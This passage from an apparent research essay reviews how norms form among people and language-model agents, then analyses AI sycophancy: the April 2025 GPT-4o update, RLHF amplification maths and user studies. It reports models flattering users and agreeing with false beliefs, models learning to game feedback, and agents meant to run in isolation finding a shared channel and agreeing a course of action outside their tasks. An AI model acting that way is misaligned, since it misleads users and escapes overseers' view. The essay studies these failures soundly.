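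Groups of language models can also develop a convention without an existing rule. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired 24 agents at random and had each choose one of ten letters. The two agents in a pair each gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters and didn't know that it belonged to a larger group. An agent's reward depends entirely on whether another agent agrees with it, although the game involves no praise or blame.

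With three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter by about round 15. Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, although any letter would have worked equally well. This happened even with models that had shown no preference on their first choice.

The researchers traced this bias in a version with only two letters, Q and M. Agents running Llama 3.1 70B chose M 51% of the time at first, which is consistent with chance, and 56% of the time by their third encounter. The increase came from how they reacted to failure. After failing with M and then Q, agents went back to M 85% of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, they went back to Q only 45% of the time. M therefore succeeded slightly more often, and each success encouraged agents to use it again.

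Chance may matter less in larger groups. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) finds that interaction can strengthen a model's bias, override it or create a new one, and that above a certain group size the outcome becomes predictable. A large group may therefore be less affected by early accidents than the berry planters were, but more affected by slight biases that don't show up when researchers test an agent alone. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) finds that as groups grow, the majority's influence tends to hold steady or strengthen and the agents' own bias to weaken.

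The result can also depend on which agents meet. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated large groups in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, using choice probabilities taken from four models. When any two of 1,000 GPT-4o agents could meet, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs. When each agent had only four neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs. With 100,000 agents and four neighbours each, "he" won every run.

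*In Search of Machine Normativity* objects that in experiments like that of Ashery and colleagues, the researchers supply both the payoffs and the goal. The agents in the letter game settled on a letter, but the researchers gave them the reason to agree on one. Conventions can also form without such a setup. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which agents meant to run in isolation found a shared channel. Within hours they developed conventions for communicating, and within days they had agreed on a course of action outside their assigned tasks.

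### Small groups that overturn a convention

Once a group agrees on a letter, an agent that tries another one loses points. A committed minority, whose members always use the alternative even when they lose points, can still change the convention if it is large enough. Ashery and colleagues cite a threshold of 25% in experiments with people. Among the language models they tested, the threshold ranged from 2% with Llama 3 70B to 67%, a majority, with Llama 2 70B. In some Llama 3.1 groups, agents abandoned the weaker letter without any committed minority.

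The threshold also depends on the direction of the change. In simulated DeepSeek populations choosing between two words for emotions, Flint and colleagues found that a minority of 3% could replace one word with the other, but changing it back took more than 63%. A convention that resists one alternative can therefore still be easy to replace with another.

Where committed agents sit in a network can matter as much as how many there are. In the most uneven network that Passaro and colleagues tested, the median threshold was 3% when committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they held random positions, and 35% when they held the least-connected ones.

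In principle, a committed minority could also move a group from a bad convention to a better one. But in the naming games, dissenters only lose points, which makes no difference to agents that never change their choice. In a field of blue berries, agents that insisted on planting green would risk being zapped and then frozen or removed from the game, so changing the norm might take a larger minority.

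## People who enforce norms they privately oppose

Agents that would earn twice as much from green berries may still punish anyone who plants green berries in a blue field. People also punish others for breaking norms they privately dislike. Fear of blame explains why someone follows such a norm, but not why they would criticise a person who breaks it, since the criticism helps keep the norm in place.

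*The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) suggests that people enforce norms they privately oppose in order to look sincere. Someone who complies only to win approval may worry that others will notice, and criticising a rule-breaker is an easy way to pass for a true supporter. In a witch hunt, for instance, people could save themselves by accusing their neighbours, which gave everyone more reason to be afraid. The title refers to Hans Christian Andersen's story in which a whole town praises an emperor's non-existent clothes for fear of seeming stupid.

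### Why some unpopular norms are easy to break

Suppose a famous professor gives a lecture that makes no sense, and the audience applauds. *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) describes several ways this could happen.

In herd behaviour, people are unsure what to think and copy others who seem to know better. A listener who can't judge the lecture may applaud because everyone else does. In pluralistic ignorance, people privately reject a norm but wrongly believe that most others accept it. A listener may be fairly sure the lecture was nonsense but think the rest of the audience admired it. In 1993, psychologists found a similar pattern among college students, most of whom were less comfortable with heavy drinking than they thought other students were.

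False enforcement means punishing others for breaking a norm that you privately oppose. For example, someone who thought a lecture was nonsense might sneer at a colleague who says so.

Herd behaviour and pluralistic ignorance both rest on a mistake, so better information can end them. If one colleague calls the lecture nonsense and nothing bad happens, others may soon admit that they agree. With false enforcement, the colleague does face ridicule, and the people who kept quiet were right to be afraid. Even someone who suspects that the whole audience secretly agrees has a reason to keep quiet. The result is norm capture even though almost everyone in the group wants the norm gone. In Kitts's simulations, by contrast, group members had their own reasons to discourage work.

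### The emperor's dilemma model

Centola and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents on a grid, usually with eight neighbours each. A few are believers, who support the norm and always follow it. The rest are disbelievers, who oppose it. Their strength of conviction, S, is spread evenly between 0 and 0.38. At the start, all agents act on their beliefs and none enforces anything.

Agents can observe what their neighbours do and enforce, but not what they believe. The pressure on a disbeliever is:

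pressure = (neighbours enforcing the norm − neighbours enforcing deviance) / all neighbours

The disbeliever complies if the pressure is greater than S. It also enforces the norm if the pressure is greater than S + K. The researchers set K, the extra pressure needed for enforcement, at 0.125.

For example, if a disbeliever has a conviction of 0.3, and three of its eight neighbours enforce the norm while none opposes it, the pressure is 3/8, or 0.375, so it complies. It doesn't yet enforce the norm, because that takes a pressure above 0.425. If a fourth neighbour starts enforcing, the pressure rises to 0.5 and the disbeliever enforces it too, which adds to the pressure on its other neighbours.

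Agents that act on their beliefs follow a different rule. They enforce their beliefs if S multiplied by the share of neighbours acting against those beliefs is greater than K. Believers have an S of 1, so they enforce the norm when at least two of their eight neighbours break it, and stop when nearly everyone complies. Disbelievers under pressure instead become more likely to enforce the norm as more of their neighbours enforce it.

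### When a few believers are enough

When every agent could observe all the others, five believers could not start a cascade, in which each new enforcer pushes others into enforcing. They created a pressure of only about 0.005, and even the weakest disbeliever needs more than 0.125 to start enforcing. Believers had to make up about a third of the population to start a cascade.

Five believers scattered at random across the grid also failed to spread the norm, but when the believers were next to each other, it almost always took over. A disbeliever bordering three of them faces a pressure of 0.375, enough to make about two-thirds of disbelievers enforce the norm. Each disbeliever who gives in adds to the pressure on agents further out. Eventually the believers stop enforcing because everyone around them complies, and the disbelievers keep the norm going without them. Adding an equal number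 of opponents with unshakeable convictions didn't prevent this.

The norm spreads because agents see only their own neighbourhood, where support may look much stronger than it is overall. Links between distant parts of a network usually help news or disease to spread, but they hindered the norm. When the researchers replaced more than about 1% of local ties with random ones, cascades became smaller and rarer, and above 10% they stopped altogether. A disbeliever gives in only under pressure from several neighbours at once, whereas a rumour can pass through a single contact. Random ties make nearby agents less likely to share the same enforcing neighbours, and connect agents to places where nobody enforces the norm.

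More believers could also make the norm less effective. Scattered believers stop enforcing the norm once everyone around them complies, so they leave pockets of deviance elsewhere alone. Centola and colleagues found that under some conditions five believers succeeded where 500 failed. A tight cluster of believers avoided this problem because those at its edge still had deviant neighbours.

In another version, disbelievers who had enforced the norm for long enough came to believe in it, and the norm collapsed. In a typical run, everyone except the original believers was enforcing it by step 80, but by step 600 two-thirds of the population refused to comply. The disbelievers with the weakest convictions converted first. After converting, they no longer needed to prove their sincerity, and their convictions were too weak to make them enforce the norm for its own sake. Once they stopped enforcing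 it, the pressure on everyone else fell.

Full connection prevents such a norm from starting but doesn't necessarily end one that already exists. If everyone in a fully connected population already enforces the norm, the pressure is close to 1 and no disbeliever will stop enforcing it.

### The wine and text experiments

The model is built on the assumption that people who comply under pressure will also punish others. Willer and colleagues tested this by asking 52 students to rate three cups of non-alcoholic wine. The first two cups came from the same bottle, and the third was the same wine with vinegar added. Before answering, each student saw ratings from four computer-simulated tasters, who praised the first cup and mostly rated the second lower than the one with vinegar. A fifth simulated taster, who answered after the student, gave the first two cups the same rating.

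The students then graded one another's tasting ability. Half graded publicly and half anonymously, and they didn't know which it would be when they rated the wine. Of the 51 students whose data survived a computer crash, 27 had followed the group by rating the second cup below the first. Among these 27, those who graded publicly put the conforming tasters above the dissenter, while those who graded anonymously favoured the dissenter. The other students favoured the dissenter either way.

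To check what people thought without group pressure, the researchers had 17 others rate the wines alone. These 17 rated the first two cups about equally and both well above the third. Some of the 27 students may still have honestly preferred the first cup, since 11 others preferred the second despite the group. But students who honestly preferred it should have given the same grades in public and in private.

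In a pilot with 18 people, the simulated tasters praised the vinegar wine instead, and participants ignored them. Mild pressure may therefore produce false enforcement only when people somewhat doubt their own judgment, which makes false enforcement harder to distinguish from herd behaviour in practice.

In the second experiment, 76 students read an excerpt from a deliberately nonsensical article by the physicist Alan Sokal, attributed to an invented Harvard professor. The 16 who rated it privately gave it an average of 1.56, between a C and a D. The other 60, who rated it publicly after four simulated readers had praised it, gave it an average of 2.73, about a B−. Students who had praised the text graded its admirers above a lone critic when their grades were public, but graded both about the same when their grades were private. The evidence that they secretly sided with the critic is therefore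 weaker here than in the wine experiment.

A third experiment tested whether enforcement makes someone look sincere. Forty-five students read about a person who had publicly praised the same text. In one version, the person gave a fellow admirer 8 out of 10 for competence and a critic 3. In the other, both got 5. The students then guessed how the person had rated the text in an earlier, confidential questionnaire. They guessed 7.7 out of 10 on average for the person who had marked down the critic and 6.3 for the one who hadn't. They were also less likely to suspect the harsher grader of pretending.

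These experiments involved strangers who could criticise each other without losing anything. False enforcement might be less common when people lose something by punishing others, and more common in groups whose members depend on each other's approval.

### When enforcers look suspicious

Many languages have sayings about accusers who are guilty themselves, such as the English "whoever smelt it dealt it". Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2017), in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, argue that the third experiment made enforcers look sincere partly because someone had asked for their opinion. They tested this with a story about six new college students discussing whether to ban alcohol on campus. Five publicly oppose a ban, and the sixth turns out to support one. An administrator then reveals that one of the five had also supported a ban in an anonymous questionnaire.

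In some versions, the open supporter hints that he knows who the secret supporter is. One of the five students then criticises the open supporter, either unprompted or because the administrator has asked for everyone's assessment. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how likely it was that this critic was the secret supporter. The studies had 509 participants with the threat of exposure and 574 without it.

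| Situation | Student who criticises | Student who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for an opinion, with threat | 4.62 | 6.74 |
| Not asked, with threat | 6.02 | 3.83 |
| Asked for an opinion, no threat | 4.23 | 6.32 |
| Not asked, no threat | 4.49 | 4.26 |

When the administrator asks for an opinion, refusing to criticise looks like support for the dissenter. When nobody asks, a student can stay silent without seeming to take sides, so speaking up makes others wonder why. The threat matters because it gives a secret supporter a reason to pretend otherwise.

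Volunteering criticism therefore looks least convincing when people have the most reason to fake it. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan suggest that this could leave norms underenforced, but their participants only read about the choice rather than making it. During China's Cultural Revolution, people kept denouncing each other even though denunciations attracted suspicion. The results are also consistent with widespread false enforcement in systems that require members to rate each other, because nobody there has to volunteer criticism.

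### Harmful norms that people may support

People can also enforce a harmful norm sincerely. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017), groups of four could contribute to a fund that paid each member 0.2 for every unit put in, so the group lost 0.2 on each unit. People contributed an average of 0.7 units per round when they couldn't punish each other. When they could, they contributed 3.4 and earned less overall.

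In a follow-up, more than half of participants said it was inappropriate to contribute nothing. But the researchers had offered them money for guessing the most common answer, so their answers reflect what they thought others disapproved of. The norm could have rested on sincere support, pluralistic ignorance or false enforcement.

*Anti-social norms* describes a clearer gap between private and public views. In Colombia, the norm "don't be a toad" means that people should mind their own business and not inform on others. Most players in the study considered the norm inappropriate but expected the majority to invoke it. Outcomes were normally fairer when a third party could punish unfair behaviour, but this benefit reversed completely once players could invoke the norm.

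### What ends an unpopular norm

*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) examines how groups abandon a norm that no longer suits them. The researchers divided 1,020 people into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each round, people met in random pairs and each chose blue or green. Everyone earned more from blue at first, but over time each person came to earn more from green. If a pair chose different colours, both paid a penalty, and whoever had chosen the less common colour paid more.

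The tipping threshold is the share of the group that must change before the rest have an incentive to follow:

threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p

Here b is the benefit of choosing one's preferred colour and p is the maximum penalty. If b is 40% of p, the threshold is 30%. The researchers predicted that groups would change when the threshold was below about 35%. They also tried several ways to encourage change in groups with a higher threshold.

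| Condition | Threshold | Groups that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from changing | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Members set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of members' preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for the first to change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
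| Faster feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

Everyone knew how preferences were shifting, so pluralistic ignorance can't explain why the baseline groups stayed with blue. Members who could set the penalty themselves raised it over time, even though a lower one would have helped them move to the colour they preferred. Andreoni and colleagues attribute this apparent false enforcement to people avoiding the cost of the transition and passing on their own losses, rather than trying to look sincere.

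The poll told people little they couldn't have worked out themselves. It probably worked because it led them to expect that others would change at the same time. Timing also mattered in *Time Lag and Communication in Changing Unpopular Norms* (Gërxhani and Bruggeman, 2015), which found that a delay between supporting a change and seeing it happen helped preserve an unpopular norm. Communication helped people coordinate their current actions but not their future ones.

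Pluralistic ignorance can be hard to break among language models. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), one agent openly opposed a norm and asked whether others shared its concerns. For seven of the eight models tested, this set off a wave of honest answers in fewer than 26% of cases, and Kimi-K2.7 agents never responded this way in 100 scenarios. The exception was GPT-4o, at 48%.

### Punishing as the group punishes

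Vinitsky and colleagues' agents also punish what others punish, and this bandwagon effect can trap a group in a similar way. But the agents have no private opposition to hide, and they don't punish to look sincere.

As a result, letting agents see the whole population stops the norm from spreading in the emperor's dilemma, whereas the public record of punishments helped Vinitsky and colleagues' agents establish one.

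A poll showing that most of these agents would prefer another norm wouldn't change their reward for punishing. To free the group from the norm, the designers would have to retrain the classifier on different punishments or remove the reward.

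## Chat assistants trained on users' approval

In Willer and colleagues' experiments, students gave a dissenter lower grades when others could see the grades they gave. Someone who gives a chatbot a thumbs-up has no such audience and is usually sincere. But the rating only shows that the person liked the answer, and people tend to like answers that agree with them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

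OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update combined several changes, including ways to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change had contributed.

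Besides flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released it based on the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

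The user trial was a weak safeguard because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. A model that had learned to please people was likely to do well in the trial.

By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and users' reactions that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

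OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later it committed to testing for sycophancy before each release and to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if user trials looked good. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, a commentary on the episode, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe, who thought it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

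Sharma and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for its truthfulness and other qualities. Williams and colleagues had also found that models trained on user feedback can learn to target the users whose feedback they can game. The models' average behaviour could hide this, since most users would see nothing wrong.

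### How comparisons become a score

These findings left open why training would increase sycophancy instead of just preserving what was already there. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) answer this with a mathematical model. They consider prompts in which the user reveals a false belief, for example by asking whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adding that the answer is probably yes. The assistant can agree or correct the user. They define its sycophancy as the probability that it agrees, averaged over many such prompts.

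In RLHF, the reward model turns raters' comparisons into scores, commonly with the Bradley-Terry model from 1952:

probability that raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two answers' scores. Training adjusts the scores to make these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. Equal scores mean raters choose each answer half the time. A gap of 0.5 means they choose the higher-scoring answer 62% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding 10 to every score would leave them unchanged.

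Conversely, if raters choose an answer with probability p, the gap in scores is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A fairly mild preference for agreement, 62% to 38%, is enough to give an agreeing answer a score of 1 and a correction a score of 0.5.

### How training reweights a model's answers

When reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, a number β sets the optimisation strength. A larger β weakens the penalty for moving away from the base model, the one that training started from. If the optimisation works perfectly, the result is:

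new probability of an answer = base probability × e^(β × score) / Z

Z is the average of e^(β × score) over the base model's answers, and it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In this idealised form, training only changes how often the model gives answers it could already give.

Suppose the base model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, agreement scores 1, and correction scores 0.5. At strength 1, the weight on agreement is 0.3 × 2.718, or 0.815, and the weight on correction is 0.7 × 1.649, or 1.154. The rate of agreement rises to 0.815 / 1.969, or 41%. The table extends the calculation to stronger optimisation, to a base model that rarely agrees, and to raters who prefer corrections by the same margin.

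| Agreement in the base model | What raters prefer | At strength 1 | At strength 4 | At strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Agreement | 41% | 76% | 98% |
| 1% | Agreement | 2% | 7% | 60% |
| 30% | Correction | 21% | 5% | Under 1% |

Shapira and colleagues prove a general rule for how much any behaviour changes:

increase in the behaviour = Cov(behaviour, e^(β × score)) / Z

Cov is the covariance across the base model's answers, which is positive if the behaviour is more common among answers with a large e^(β × score) and negative if it is less common. Training increases sycophancy exactly when this covariance, divided by Z and averaged over the prompts, is positive.

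For a behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, the rule becomes:

increase = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the base model's rate of agreement, m₁ is the average of e^(β × score) among agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average among corrections. In the example at strength 1, the formula gives 0.21 × (2.718 − 1.649) / 1.969, or about 0.114, the rise from 30% to 41%.

The factor p × (1 − p) explains the second row of the table. It is 0.21 when the base model agrees with the user 30% of the time, but about 0.01 when it agrees 1% of the time. Training therefore has little agreement to amplify in a model that gives the right answer whatever the user believes.

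When optimisation is weak, the increase is roughly β × p × (1 − p) × the gap in average scores, so its direction depends on whether agreement or correction scores higher on average. Strong optimisation makes the highest scores matter more. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while one correction in a hundred scores 3 and the rest score 0. Starting from 30%, agreement rises to 49% at strength 1 but falls to about 9% at strength 3, because the rare high-scoring corrections dominate. Conversely, a few very high-scoring flattering answers could increase sycophancy even though corrections score higher on average.

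### Where the bias comes from

Shapira and colleagues trace the problem to the raters, whose judgments produce the scores. They measure rater bias as the log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, averaged over every possible pairing of the two. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices exactly, this average equals the gap in average scores between agreeing and correcting answers. If the model fits only roughly, a large enough bias still guarantees that agreement scores higher, but a small one may not.

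The win rate of agreement alone isn't enough to predict whether optimisation will increase it. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are slightly negative, so weak optimisation would make agreement less common.

Balancing the opinions in the data would not help either. Raters may favour whichever answer matches the user's view on, for example, a four-day week. The reward model can then learn to reward agreement, even if both sides appear equally often.

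Raters might reward agreement with a user's mistake because it seems kinder, or because they share the mistake. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving technical problems with a chatbot, describes a participant who had a mistaken theory about why a model was performing badly. When the chatbot corrected the theory, the participant ignored its suggested fixes and later rated it as unreliable, partly because they still didn't believe its diagnosis.

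Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training will produce more sycophancy when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answer. A user with a misconception brings it to the rating as well as the prompt, whereas an independent rater might share it only by chance. They haven't tested this, but ChatGPT users do rate answers to their own prompts when they click thumbs up or down.

### When approval training is safe

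On this account, training on approval is fairly safe for questions where the model already resists false suggestions, even if raters are somewhat biased, as long as the optimisation is mild. It is riskier where the model wavers, which is probably common in personal advice because often no fact can settle the question.

The protection also weakens with each round of training. Suppose a developer trains a model at strength 4, then repeats the process twice with the same raters, each time using the previous result as the base model. Agreement would rise from 1% to 7%, then 36%, then 80%. A developer who compared each version only with the previous one would be using a worse standard each time.

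Much also depends on the other reward signals. Suppose the main signal scores correcting the user 0.5 higher than agreeing, while thumbs ratings score agreeing 1 higher. If thumbs ratings get 30% of the weight, correcting the user still scores 0.05 higher overall. At 40%, agreeing scores 0.1 higher, and training begins to increase the agreement it used to suppress. These numbers are invented, but they show how changes that pass their tests individually, as OpenAI's did, could together make training favour agreement.

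### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers can also use a reward model without retraining anything. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. The increase in a behaviour is then:

increase = N × Cov(behaviour, U^(N−1))

U is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than the given one. In the example, agreement always outscores correction, so the user sees a correction only if all N answers are corrections. If the base model agrees 30% of the time, the chance of agreement with four answers is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If it agrees 1% of the time, the chance is about 4%. The size of the gap between the scores doesn't matter here, so agreement would be chosen just as often if it scored 0.51 and correction 0.5.

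To test their theory, Shapira and colleagues took questions with known answers, added a user's false belief or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", and had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the answers. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This proportion was similar for all three reward models, although the largest model was more than ten times the size of the smallest.

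The researchers then had a different language model answer the same prompts. Choosing the best answer from a larger set made the chosen answer more sycophantic where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic where correction had scored higher. This second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

The 30% to 40% figure is less certain than the direction of the changes. The researchers produced the two sets of answers by instructing the model either to support the user or to put accuracy first. These instructions may have changed the tone as well as the content, so the reward models may partly have been scoring warmth or confidence. Commercial reward models are also often much larger than the ones tested.

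### A penalty for agreement

If the reward model overvalues agreement, a developer can subtract the excess:

corrected score = score − λ, for answers that agree with a false belief

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀), or 0 if this is negative

In the example, λ is 0.5, so both kinds of answer score 0.5 and training leaves agreement at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies no more sycophantic than the base model, the resulting policy is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. It should therefore keep as much as possible of what raters taught the model about everything else. But it only stops sycophancy from growing and doesn't reduce the original 30%.

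Working out λ separately for every prompt would be impractical, so a developer would use one value for all of them. A single value limits average agreement, but agreement can still rise on some prompts. The developer also needs to know which beliefs are false, since penalising agreement with true ones would teach the model to be contrary. The penalty relies on a detector that can recognise even hinted agreement. A language model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

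Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

### What agreement does to people

The model treats raters' preferences as fixed. If agreeable answers change how people judge a situation, they may also change what people approve of next.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On Reddit posts where the community had decided the poster was wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

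The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat. Half talked to an assistant that took their side about as readily as commercial models do, and the rest talked to one that disapproved of what they had done. Those who got agreement rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when people only imagined a conflict and read a single reply. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had heard criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had heard agreement.

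Telling people the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its effect on their judgment. Many also described the agreeable assistant as objective or fair, though it had only repeated their own view.

The experiments can't show whether people would have been better off with no advice, because both assistants took a side. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral assistant, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as support.

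Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included a group without AI. Their 1,500 participants each made 10 decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest or how much money to share with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot, which gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it.

Despite this, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. On questions with a correct answer, the chatbot also made people slightly more accurate. A version instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but didn't push them further apart than having no chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that AI advice would increase the divide.

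Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it, while still learning from the facts and counterarguments that come with it. In their data, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leaning than others. Such discounting would limit the harm from ordinary sycophancy, but not from a sudden increase like the GPT-4o update, which users hadn't learned to expect.

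The two sets of results are compatible, because an agreeable assistant can be worse than a critical one and still better than none. The topics also differ, since people have more reason to defend themselves in a quarrel with a friend than in an investment exercise. On politics, Conlon and Schwardmann cite a study by Rathje and colleagues, which found that standard models had no effect on attitudes to four polarised issues, although models made explicitly sycophantic sometimes did.

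### How much agreement users want

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they also trusted the agreeable assistant more and were 13% more inclined to return to it. A developer who trained on these ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gave 500 people short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then asked which one they most wanted to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice.

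This preference seems to have a limit. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and measured how often it endorsed a user's stated opinion, and how often it was right about facts after a simulated user pushed back.

| Instructions | Agreed with the user's opinion | Accurate under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
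| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement first | 89.5% | 8.7% |

About 400 people then used these versions, or a mildly sycophantic one, to discuss policy or improve an email. They found the most accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they didn't rate either sycophantic version above the one without instructions. Which version they used made no significant difference to how often they changed their minds or how good their emails were.

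Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. If this holds generally, training on approval would discourage candour but wouldn't increase flattery indefinitely. But the people who tried the GPT-4o update before its release seemed to like it, so a short trial may not show when a model has become too sycophantic.

People's ratings also depend on the question they are asked. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who rated chatbots specifically for sycophancy easily told the more sycophantic ones from the less sycophantic. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, participants who hadn't been told to look for a difference rated a sycophantic chatbot and a more candid one about equally for helpfulness and reliability. Users who click a thumbs-up button aren't asked about flattery, so developers shouldn't expect those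 clicks to reveal it.

These experiments show that a single conversation can leave users more certain of their own view and more eager to return, which would make them more lenient judges of an agreeable assistant. Regular users who learn to discount flattery would instead judge such an assistant more strictly. None of the experiments followed the same people long enough to see whether their standards for rating answers changed.

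### Measurements since the rollback

Later models are less sycophantic in developers' own tests. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a listing of benchmark results dated December 2025, gives the prevalence of sycophancy as 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for its reasoning version. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* reports that, in early tests with real users, the main GPT-5 model reduced the prevalence of sycophancy by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

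In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, the company's term for replies that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. This suggests that efforts to reduce flattery can go too far.

Independent results from late 2026 are less encouraging. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. The average model was about as sycophantic as the one in their experiment, and newer models were no less sycophantic than older ones. Naveed and Fain reported in November that GPT-5.4-mini still often gave in when a user insisted on a wrong answer. A model can stop gushing and still give in under pressure, so improvement on a company's test may not carry over to these independent tests.

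Naveed and Fain's accuracy instruction recovered much of the loss without retraining, but a company that judged the change by user ratings would probably reject it.

### What user feedback is good for

Even so, users know things that no one else can easily check, such as whether an answer solved their problem. OpenAI still considers the thumbs signal often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it gave no figures for what the signal had improved. User reactions also helped the company recognise within days the faulty update that its own tests had missed.

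Shapira and colleagues' results support this more directly. Agreement scored higher on 30% to 40% of prompts, so correction scored at least as well on the rest, even though the scores came from ordinary human preferences. Where correction scored higher, selecting for approval made the answers more truthful. For questions with a definite answer, developers can also check whether the model got it right.

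Personal advice has no such check, and OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction may help there. Users who wait a month to rate advice about a quarrel can take into account how the quarrel turned out. But a user whom the assistant talked out of apologising may never find out that an apology would have worked, and could still give the advice a thumbs-up.

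## An agent judged by a biased majority

Chatbot users may share a bias towards answers that agree with them, and collecting more ratings from the same people won't remove it. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, model a learning agent whose approvers are mostly biased. Each approver, or evaluator, scores the agent's actions as follows:

feedback = true value + bias + noise

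The agent is meant to pursue the true value, but it receives only the feedback. Random noise averages out over many scores, but bias doesn't, because it pushes the score for a given action the same way every time. Some evaluators have no bias, some favour whatever the agent is already inclined to do, and some, such as lazy annotators who reward shortcuts, penalise good work.

### Why learning the feedback well doesn't help

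Suppose the bias is large enough that the action with the highest average feedback, the popular action, isn't the one with the highest true value. Let Δ be the difference in true value between the best action and the popular one. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that after T choices, an agent that learns the feedback well has lost at least this much true value:

true loss ≥ Δ × T − C × √(T × ln T)

C is a constant that depends on the problem. The proof bounds how often the agent can avoid the popular action. Each time it does, it gives up some feedback, and a good learner's total loss of feedback grows no faster than √(T × ln T). It can therefore choose other actions only about that many times. It takes the popular action the rest of the time and loses Δ with each choice.

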